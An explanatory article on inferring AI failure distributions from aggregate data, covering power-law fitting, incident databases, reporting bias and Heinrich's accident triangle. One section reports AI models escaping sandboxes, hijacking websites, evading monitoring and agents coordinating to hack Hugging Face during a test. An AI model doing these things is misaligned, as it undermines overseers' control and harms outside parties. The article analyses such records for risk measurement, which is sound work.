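# Explaining AI failures from aggregate statistics

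## What does it mean to explain failures from aggregate data?

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system does something its makers or users did not want, such as a chatbot stating a falsehood, a software agent botching a task, or a driverless car hitting a pole. Companies, insurers, regulators and researchers collect data on many such events. This is mostly aggregate data, meaning counts, rates, sizes and times pooled over many cases, with no account of how each failure happened. Researchers can use this data to work out a failure distribution, which describes how often failures of each size or severity happen, or how often they happen at different times. Seismologists and insurers have long used such distributions, and researchers now fit them to language model errors and AI accident records. Whether a failure distribution explains anything depends partly on what needs explaining.

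On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless taxi from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, met a school bus picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), traces what happened step by step. The car stopped before any other vehicle did, then sent a query to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash, and in March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. But an engineer who reads the account can already investigate questions such as why the software needed human help and why the assistant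 got the answer wrong.

An insurer of the same fleet starts from claim counts. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, would expect 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. The study is Waymo's own summary of research it did with Swiss Re, and both injury claims were still open at the time. These figures are a reasonable basis for a premium, but nobody could infer from them that a failure involved a stop arm or a remote assistant in Michigan.

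### Outputs, tasks and incidents

Counting failures requires first defining "failure", a word that writers on AI use at three levels. A failed output is one wrong answer from a model. A failed task is a job that an agent (a model that plans, calls software tools and acts over many steps) did not complete properly. An incident is an event that harms people or property.

Component failures, task failures and safety incidents can easily occur separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, yet no single component appears to have failed. An agent can also fail its task safely by stopping to ask a human, or reach the right answer after several unsafe actions. A developer who makes an agent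 more cautious may therefore see more failed tasks and fewer incidents.

A pattern in the severity of outputs also need not reappear in the severity of incidents, because the harm a wrong output does depends on what is downstream of it and how soon someone notices. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which classifies 150 incidents from AI systems in commercial use, found that in 34% of them a fault in one component grew as it passed through others downstream. In 51%, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

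Raw counts have another weakness at every level because they leave out exposure, the amount of use (queries, hours, miles, tasks) during which failures could have happened. Pan and colleagues reanalysed California test records from December 2017 to November 2019 for disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 disengagements and its competitor Zoox had 58, but per thousand miles Waymo had 0.083 and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Pan and colleagues also warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, without an explicit model of severity.

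Incident databases are even harder to use, because most of them draw on news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a rising count combines changes in how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use does. Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. When they searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from a few entries that summarise reports about many users.

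### Densities, survival functions and tails

Let $x$ be the size of a failure, measured for example in dollars lost or people injured. The density $p(x)$ gives the relative frequency of each size, so the share of failures with sizes between $x$ and $x + dx$ is $p(x)\,dx$. The survival function $S(x)$ is the share of failures larger than $x$, which is the area under the density to the right of $x$. When $x$ is a time, $S(x)$ is the share of cases that last longer than $x$. The survival function is usually more convenient for studying rare, large cases because one can plot it without first grouping the data into bins.

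Three shapes come up again and again. In an exponential distribution with mean $m$,

$$S(x) = e^{-x/m},$$

so each further step of length $m$ cuts the remaining share by the same factor, about 2.7. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the size follows the normal bell curve. The physicist Mark Newman's standard review gives the abundance of North American bird species as a probable example (Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). A power law has the density and survival function

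$$p(x) = Cx^{-\alpha}, \qquad S(x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size at which the law holds. Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, which is why people speak of a power-law tail.

The power in the survival function, $\alpha - 1$, is the tail index. A smaller tail index means relatively more very large cases. Newman generated a million random numbers with a density exponent $\alpha$ of 2.5, and their survival function fell with a power of 1.5. People often confuse the two numbers, and the notation varies between papers. Newman's review uses $\alpha$ for the density exponent, while *Anomalous Platelet Transport & Fat-Tailed Distributions* (2020) uses it for the tail index. Here $\alpha$ always means the density exponent.

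A distribution has a heavy tail if its share of very large cases shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, lognormals, and stretched exponentials of the form $e^{-ax^b}$ with $b$ less than 1 all have heavy tails, so "heavy-tailed" is a much weaker claim than "power law". For example, *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors in the outputs of 21 language models. It found that most of the severity distributions had heavier tails than an exponential, in a loose sense suited to a short severity scale, but that a clean power law was not the best fit for any of them.

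A worked example brings out the difference. Suppose that failures follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5. Of all failures above some size $x$, the share larger than $10x$ is

$$\frac{S(10x)}{S(x)} = 10^{-1.5} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2%. The size $x$ has dropped out, so the answer is the same for small losses and for enormous ones. For an exponential distribution the same ratio is $e^{-9x/m}$, which collapses as $x$ grows. The table gives the share for losses in dollars. The exponential has a mean of 10,000 dollars. The lognormal has a median of 10,000 dollars, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten.

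| Of losses above this size (dollars) | share more than ten times this size: power law, tail index 1.5 | lognormal | exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 59% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 32% | 0.012% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 14% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 5.9% | practically 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.2% | 2.3% | practically 0 |

An exponential distribution is easy to tell from a power law, but a lognormal declines so gradually that it can look like one over a limited range. Telling those two apart in real incident data takes a proper statistical test.

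The constant column is an instance of scale invariance: the ratio between the frequencies of cases of size $x$ and $10x$ is the same for every $x$. Newman's illustration is computer files. If files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, then under scale invariance files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte. Only power laws behave like this, and the proof is short. Scale invariance means that $p(bx) = g(b)\,p(x)$ for every factor $b$, where $g(b)$ does not depend on $x$. Setting $x = 1$ gives $g(b) = p(b)/p(1)$. Putting that back in, differentiating with respect to $b$ and then setting $b = 1$ leaves

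$$x\,\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{p'(1)}{p(1)}\,p(x),$$

and the only solutions are powers of $x$.

### When the average of past losses misleads

A power law has an infinite mean if its tail index is 1 or less, and an infinite variance (the average squared distance from the mean) if its tail index is 2 or less. In terms of the density exponent $\alpha$, these limits are 2 and 3. The mean is the sum of $x\,p(x)$ over all sizes, and at $\alpha = 2$ this quantity falls off as $1/x$, too slowly for the sum to be finite.

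Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, the average from one batch of losses is no guide to the next, because occasionally a single loss outweighs all the others in its batch. The typical largest of $n$ losses grows as $n$ raised to the power 1/(tail index). *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018), a study of errors in scientific measurement, cites a tail index of about 0.7 for the severity of nuclear accidents. At that value, the worst accident in a record ten times as long is typically about 27 times as severe, and the average severity rises as the record lengthens.

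With the tail index of 1.5 from the example, the mean is finite (three times the minimum size) but the variance is infinite. The average of past losses still converges to the true mean, but its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of losses instead of the square root, so a hundred times as much data makes it about 4.6 times as accurate rather than ten times. The average is also too low more often than not, because most samples miss the rare, large losses that raise the true mean. The largest 1% of losses account for about 22% of the total, compared with less than 6% under an exponential distribution.

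This matters in practice to insurers, who rely on pooling many independent policies to make the loss per policy predictable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling the worst cases, and that pooling breaks down when the tails are heavy enough. Pooling still helps at a tail index of 1.5, though more slowly than usual, but at 1 or below it can do harm. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) takes six sets of operational losses (from failed processes, people or systems) for which an earlier study had estimated infinite means, and advises holding just one risk this extreme instead of spreading exposure over several. Real losses have a ceiling, since nobody can lose more than there is, so an infinite mean is a feature of the fitted curve and not of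 the world. But if the ceiling lies far above any recorded loss, the average of past losses is as unstable as it would be with an infinite mean.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Describing a distribution, predicting new cases from it, explaining its shape and explaining a single failure are separate tasks. Bailey's paper includes all four, on a subject with unusually good data.

Bailey analyzed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors were normally distributed, the difference would exceed five times the combined uncertainty in about six pairs in ten million. In the comparisons between laboratories, it did so in 12% of pairs. Curves with power-law tails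 fitted the data well, with tail indices between about 1.6 and 3.5.

To predict that the next such comparison has a 12% chance of a gross disagreement, one has to assume that it comes from the same population as the old ones. For laboratory measurements that is fairly safe: dropping all results from before 2000 hardly changed most of the tails. For AI systems it is much less so. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, observes that every software release changes the risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes only gradually. A new city changes the risk too. Actuaries deal with thin records by mixing a city's own failure rate with the average over all cities, giving the city's own record a weight of

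$$Z = \frac{w}{w + K},$$

where $w$ is the city's exposure and $K$ is large when the records are noisy or the cities much alike. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, and the weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46. Even in cities where Waymo had driven for years, then, more than half of the estimate came from elsewhere. For a city without any driverless miles $w$ is zero, and all of it does.

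Explaining the shape means saying why the tail is a power law with a low index rather than a bell curve. Bailey proposes that researchers check their results for consistency, and that these checks are more likely to reveal a large hidden error than a small one. If hidden errors initially follow a power law and each must go undetected by $N$ independent measurements, the errors that remain have a tail index of roughly $N - 1$ plus the exponent of the original law. An index near 2 would mean that there are very few independent checks, which is plausible to people with laboratory experience. The model assumes one power law to derive another. Bailey acknowledges this and relies on general arguments about how complex systems fail.

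None of this explains any particular wrong result. For years, several nuclear half-lives measured at NIST, the US standards institute, disagreed with everyone else's. Staff there eventually found that a ring holding the samples in position had been slowly slipping for 35 years. They could not have discovered this by studying the curve, and the discovery does not explain the curve either. NIST also brought in an entire new team to find out why one of its measurements of Planck's constant was off. The team did not find the reason, but the measurement is still part of the distribution.

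The slipping ring is a simple example of a mechanistic explanation, which describes the parts of a system, what they do and how together they produce the failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives a fuller one, for a car that hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Such a collision could occur when four conditions held together: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface; the perception software gave the pole a low damage score; the pole lay in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else near it that the car would have steered around. Removing any one condition would have prevented the crash, and Waymo addressed two by updating the software and the map for all 672 vehicles. Finding out how often the four conditions coincide in a year of driving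 requires counting. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a statistical pattern can ever explain in its own right.

Aggregate data is also needed to judge whether a repair worked. Waymo notified regulators of a software recall over the school buses in December 2025, a month before the car in Austin drove past one. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began to investigate whether the fix had been effective, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo said the corrected software was on every car by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents date from after that day, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests the repair may not have worked, but comparing the incident rates before and after that day would require knowing how many stopped school buses the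 cars met in each period.

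## Do recorded AI incidents follow a power law?

Published evidence does not show that recorded AI incidents follow a power law. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to more than 54,000 incidents assembled from the news, but it measured an incident's size by the number of news reports about it. Databases that grade harm use ratings such as "minor" and "severe" rather than the numerical sizes needed to fit a power law. Every public database also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or reported, and these omissions can change the shape of the distribution as well as the total.

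### How to test for a power law

Taking logarithms of the survival function of a power law gives

$$\ln S(x) = -(\alpha-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{x_{\min}},$$

which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, researchers have plotted their data this way, seen something roughly straight and read the exponent off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how unreliable this is. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all starting at 15, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also generated 10,000 values from a power law with α equal to 2.5 and fitted a line to the histogram, which gave 1.39 with a stated error of only 0.05. Fitting a line to the survival function came much closer, at 2.487, but the stated error was 0.0003,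 far too small to include the true value. Survival plots also look smoother than the data deserve, because each point includes every case beyond it and so neighbouring points cannot scatter independently.

The lognormal is the hardest rival to rule out by eye. The logarithm of its density is

$$\ln p(x) = -\ln x - \frac{(\ln x - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$. On logarithmic axes this is a parabola, and the larger $\sigma$ is, the less it bends.

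Clauset and colleagues therefore replace the ruler with a calculation. They estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For $n$ sizes $x_i$ at or above $x_{\min}$ the answer is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})},$$

with a standard error of about $(\hat\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose a database records five incidents of sizes 10, 12, 15, 30 and 200, and $x_{\min}$ is 10. The logarithms of $x_i/x_{\min}$ are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 1.10 and 3.00, which add up to 4.68, so α is 1 + 5/4.68, or about 2.07. If the database had missed the largest incident, the sum would be 1.69 and α would be 1 + 4/1.69, or about 3.37. With the largest incident, the fitted law has an infinite variance, and its mean is finite only because α is slightly above 2. Without it, both are finite, and the share of incidents above any given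 size that are more than ten times that size drops from 8.6% to 0.4%. The first estimate is already imprecise, with a standard error of 0.48, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values as a rule of thumb.

The formula needs a value for $x_{\min}$. Setting it too low includes small cases that do not follow the law, and setting it too high throws away data. For each candidate $x_{\min}$, Clauset and colleagues fit α to the sizes above it and find the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They keep the $x_{\min}$ with the smallest distance. In the example, the largest gap is at 15, where the data curve is at 60% (three of the five incidents are that size or smaller) and the fitted curve is at 35%, so the distance is about 0.25. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 values in the tail to locate $x_{\min}$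 well in trials with artificial data designed to depart only gently from a power law below $x_{\min}$.

The formula returns an α for any data, so the power law itself still has to be tested. To test the fit with a bootstrap, one generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits each in the same way, and records its gap. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real data set. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The example passes because a gap of 0.25 is ordinary for five values drawn from a power law, but with so few values, passing is very weak evidence that the data follow one.

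A power law that survives must still compete with other curves. The usual comparison is the log-likelihood ratio,

$$R = \sum_i \left[\ln p_{\text{power}}(x_i) - \ln p_{\text{rival}}(x_i)\right],$$

which is positive if the data are more probable under the power law. One then checks whether $R$ is large compared with the scatter of its terms, since a small $R$ of either sign could be luck. Against the best exponential starting at 10, the five sizes give an $R$ of about 3, so they are about 20 times as probable under the power law. But the three smallest incidents supply that entire advantage. The incidents of size 30 and 200 are slightly more probable under the exponential. A comparison can thus favour the power law overall while saying little about the large cases, which are the reason for asking.

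A lognormal cut off at $x_{\min}$ approaches a power law as closely as one likes as $\sigma$ grows, so its best fit is never worse than the power law's. If its fit is not better by more than chance, we cannot distinguish the two from the data. Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 data sets that other people had described as power laws. Several failed, and for many of the rest they could conclude only that a power law remained plausible.

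### RiskNet measures press coverage

RiskNet started from 683 million source records, most of them English-language news articles in a public web archive. Keyword filters and a language model reduced these to 777,100 reports about AI risks. Of these, 264,776 described a specific event, with an identifiable actor, an AI system and at least a time or a place. About two thirds of the event reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

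Zhang and colleagues then grouped reports that described the same event. For each report, their software retrieved the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details such as actor, system and outcome. A trained classifier estimated whether each pair described one event. A report could join a cluster only if the classifier had linked it to every report already there. This rule produced 54,386 incident clusters with an average of 4.87 reports. Of these, 16,197 contained a single report, and the largest contained 151. When Zhang and colleagues instead let reports join through chains of links, so that A and C merged because both matched B, one cluster contained more than 260,000 reports. The distribution of cluster sizes therefore depends partly on the linking rule.

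The tail of the survival function looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and Zhang and colleagues report a fitted exponent α of about 2.53. They do not say whether α describes the density or the survival function. By the usual convention it describes the density, which would make the tail index 1.53. But they print the number beside a plot of the survival function, and if it is the slope of that plot, the tail index is 2.53 and the density exponent 3.53. With a tail index of 1.53, about 3% of the tail incidents above any given size would be more than ten times that size, and the variance would be infinite. With an index of 2.53, the share would be about 0.3% and the variance would be finite.

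They also give no $x_{\min}$, fitting method, standard error, test of fit or comparison with a lognormal. The fitting method matters because report counts are whole numbers, and the maximum-likelihood formula for whole numbers differs from the one for continuous data. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole-number data with a true α of 2.5, they estimated it as 4.46.

The published totals allow two rough checks. A power law with a density exponent of 2.53 that began at one report would put about 75% of incidents in clusters of one, but in RiskNet the share is 30%. If the law holds at all, it holds only above some larger size. The published percentages also imply that about 1,900 clusters have more than 20 reports. If the power law held from there upwards, roughly 90 of them should have more than 151 reports if 2.53 is the density exponent, or about a dozen if it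 is the exponent of the cumulative distribution, but none does. Zhang and colleagues do call the distribution truncated, and they mention sparse data and finite-size effects.

The software may have cut off the tail. Each search returned 150 neighbours, which together with the report itself make 151, exactly the size of the largest cluster. This match doesn't prove a cutoff, because the two searches together could return up to 300 different reports. The strict rule may also break up real events, since it produced 476 clusters from 351 known incidents in test data.

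Even if a power law fit RiskNet perfectly, it would mainly describe news coverage, not the severity of AI failures. A cluster is large because many outlets in the collection covered the event, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the long tail as unequal attention. The tail also depends on which collection is used. In the two older public databases that they used to train their classifier, even relatively large incidents rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports. Coverage can also differ greatly from harm. A faulty benefits algorithm can hurt thousands of people before a newspaper reports on it, while a celebrity deepfake can get wide coverage and do little harm.

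### Severity ratings have an order but no distances

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closer to measuring harm. It uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of voluntary submissions. The model rates each incident on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, for 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the version of 10 June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5.

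Those numbers may not show a heavy tail. MIT counts an incident as negligible for a type of harm even if nobody reported any harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 may have involved no financial loss at all. The ratings are also noisy. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the models but a low bar. MIT also warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band, which would hide part of any tail.

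*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. It rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, 3 as substantial and none as severe, so 96% were negligible or minor. These ratings are a poor guide to injuries because they come from a field that records national-security impact. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 was rated severe. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends the injury scales that traffic-safety researchers already use.

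Even with a better choice of field, ordinal ratings would be a basic obstacle to checking for scale invariance. The check requires knowing which failures are ten times as large as others, but ordinal ratings only rank incidents by severity. The labels give no basis for treating "substantial" as ten times as bad as "negligible", and Giudici and colleagues stress that ordinal labels do not even justify treating the steps between levels as equal.

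Choosing the size of each severity level after seeing the ratings can make the same ratings fit almost any curve. Of the 75 vehicle incidents, 56% were at least minor and 4% at least substantial. If $S_k$ is the share of incidents at level $k$ or above, giving level $k$ the size $S_k^{-1/t}$ produces a perfect power law with tail index $t$, for any $t$. The table shows the vehicle ratings under four choices of sizes, with "negligible" set to 1.

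| Size given to "minor" | Size given to "substantial" | Shape of the resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 25 | power law, tail index 1 |
| 1.3 | 5 | power law, tail index 2 |
| 1.6 | 4.2 | exponential |
| 3 | 10 | close to an exponential |

The last row uses the weights that Abraham and colleagues chose for a severity-weighted trend. They based these weights loosely on a traffic-injury scale, and other weights would have been just as defensible.

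Levels with numerical boundaries are more informative, because they give each incident a rough size, such as a loss of between one and ten million dollars. MIT describes its scale as having quantifiable criteria. But five levels have only four boundaries, which gives little to test a curve against, and the top level groups together the largest incidents, which show whether the tail is heavy. In a related scale that MIT FutureTech, a research group, used in a survey of experts, the top level for financial damage runs from 100 billion dollars to more than 10 trillion, so one loss could be a hundred times larger than another and get the same rating.

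### How reporting changes the shape

Even a database that recorded dollars or injuries precisely would contain only reported failures. If $p(x)$ is the true density of failure sizes and $q(x)$ is the probability that a failure of size $x$ enters the database, the recorded density is proportional to $q(x)\,p(x)$.

A fixed reporting threshold doesn't change a power law's exponent, because power laws are scale-invariant. If a regulator requires reports of every loss above a million dollars, the reporting probability $q$ is 0 below that amount and 1 above it, and the remaining tail has the same exponent. Other distributions can be mistaken for a power law after such a cut, since a lognormal above a high threshold may look straight on a log-log plot.

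The distortion is worse when attention grows with size. If $q(x)$ is proportional to $x^k$, the recorded exponent is $\alpha - k$. Suppose the true density exponent is 3 and a failure ten times as large is ten times as likely to make the news. The recorded exponent is then 2, and the fitted mean is infinite. Among failures above a given size, the share more than ten times that size appears to be 10% instead of 1%. Because $q$ cannot exceed 1, the curve returns to its true slope beyond the size at which the press covers every failure. This kind of filter can make a power law's tail look heavier than it is, but it cannot turn an exponential tail into a power law.

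Real filters are more complicated than a power of $x$, since press coverage also depends on who was involved, where it happened and how recently something similar happened. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events covered in English and miss slow, diffuse harm. The difference can be measured in California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those filings with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, incidents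 in the database rose because coverage had surged, while Cruise's collisions in the state filings fell to almost nothing. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents from outside California, but it is hard to see how anyone could recover the distribution of collisions from the news series.

How a failure becomes public also affects the statistics. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that began as attacks in the wild or as safety failures with no attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry contains, and researchers can make agents look less harmful by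 publishing more. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, the share was 24%, and leaving out one prolific website raised it to 31%.

Reporting delays distort the newest part of any record. For the vehicle incidents, the average gap between event and report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted these delays better than an exponential or a Weibull, but they did not test a power law. Under the fitted lognormal, half the reports arrive within about 17 days, while a few take years. News report counts made today will therefore be too low for recent incidents, especially those that end in long court cases. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, so pooling them with vehicle incidents mixes nearly complete records with incomplete ones.

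Incident counts that aren't adjusted for exposure can be heavy-tailed even when every system has the same risk. If a thousand chatbots each fail once per million queries, but a handful receive most of the queries, the number of failures per chatbot will be heavy-tailed, and the shape of that distribution will reflect only popularity. Adjusting for exposure can also change a trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents, while test cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile fell slightly, though the decline was not statistically significant and the mileage covers only California. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish the number of deployed systems, task-hours or tool calls. Without such figures, they use incident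 narratives to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

### The episodes outsiders cannot see

AI companies hold far more data than any public database. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late September, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. Many had not become public.

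For comparison, the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. These totals measure different things. According to Mills, the internal episodes include both failed and successful attempts, some come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes.

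If most of the hidden episodes are mild, the public record makes the distribution look too severe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some support for this when he said the worst incident the company had seen was already public. In that incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack the company Hugging Face while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. But the investigations were still going on, and counting a severe hidden episode would make the estimate more severe. A single large case can change the exponent a lot, as the five-incident example shows.

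Internal records can also supply the exposure data that public records lack. Anthropic reported that one of its models, Opus 5.5, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test whose task was impossible to complete any other way. This is a real rate, but for conditions chosen to be hard. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a much larger search, for models that had reached the open internet from inside an evaluation. All four cases arose in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Dividing by 481 million would therefore give a misleadingly small risk, because the transcripts were not independent chances of the same failure. The relevant denominator is the number of transcripts from test environments with the same flaw.

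### Ultrafast price events

Financial markets avoid many of these problems, because exchanges record trades automatically and a price change has a definite numerical size. Neil Johnson and colleagues used such records in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), an early attempt to study the collective behaviour of algorithms from aggregate data. They searched stock prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes, which they defined as a price moving in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520. The pattern changed at durations somewhat under a second, and many extreme events were shorter than that.

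Johnson and colleagues inferred an explanation from these measurements. They argued that people cannot react that fast, so only machines trade at these speeds, and that crowds of algorithms with similar strategies cause the extreme moves by all trading the same way at once. They presented the data as consistent with this account and built a model of competing traders to support it. But price records do not identify who placed an order or why, so they cannot show that a crowd of similar algorithms caused the moves. A price spike is also not necessarily a failure, because every algorithm involved may have done what its owner intended. Although the data covered thousands of precisely timed events and did not depend on news reports, establishing the cause of the pattern still required evidence from outside the price data, such as order records that identify the traders.

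## Do small errors predict large ones?

Severe failures are rare, so there is little data on them. Minor failures are common, and if the ratio between the two were steady, an engineer could estimate the risk of a severe failure by counting minor ones. Safety professionals have tried this with workplace accidents for almost a century. In 2026, Jason Wang, an independent researcher, tried it with language models in *ERRORQUAKE*, and the method failed a test whose pass mark Wang had set in advance.

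### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929) that insurers did not record why accidents happened. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and got hurt, the insurer filed the injury under "gears". An engineer could learn from such statistics that falls or burns were the most common injuries in a steel mill, but not how to prevent them.

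Two years later, in the book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers drew this as a triangle. Heinrich thought the minor injuries were the most valuable clues to causes, and many practitioners concluded that cutting small accidents would cut serious ones in proportion.

That conclusion follows from the ratio only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Suppose wet floors cause most of the bruises at a building site and unguarded openings cause most of the deaths. Drying the floors would then reduce the bruises but not the deaths, and the ratio would change.

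Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the book's four editions and found that Heinrich kept changing what the ratio described. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. The second edition instead called them similar, and the third added that they involved the same person. Heinrich never explained the changes, and nobody has found the original data. Manuele doubts that suitable data existed, because a ratio based on 5,000 cases would need records of more than 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt. The ratio also cannot hold for every kind of accident, since it would give a worker who falls from the tenth floor a 10 in 11 chance of no injury. Heinrich counted almost any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so the ratio never gave the number of minor injuries per death.

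Minor injuries have since declined faster than serious ones. The US rate of non-fatal recordable injuries fell by 51% over 15 years while the rate of deaths fell by 25.5%, according to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals. Manuele cites a similar gap in insurance claims from 1999 to 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell about one-fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

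The ASSP article also describes a study of what caused accidents at seven multinational companies. Researchers read accident reports and judged which cases had killed or gravely injured someone, or realistically could have. About 21% of cases met this standard. In a sample of 90 cases, breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes accounted for 42% of the serious or potentially serious ones and none of the rest. Part of this difference may come from using the same reports to judge how serious a case could have been and to identify its cause. Still, a back strain from lifting a box would reveal little about the risk of falling off a scaffold.

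In March 2005, a disaster at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. An independent panel later found that BP had substantially reduced personal injuries at its refineries and wrongly taken this as a sign that its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) was acceptable, CBS News reported.

Small accidents can still give some information about large ones. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. The odds of a death at a mine rose by a factor of 6.6 for each permanently disabling injury there the year before, and by a factor of 1.1 for each injury that caused missed workdays. But larger mines have more accidents of every kind. After adjustment for hours worked and the other types of incident, the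 factor for disabling injuries fell to 1.37, and injuries that caused missed workdays had no detectable effect.

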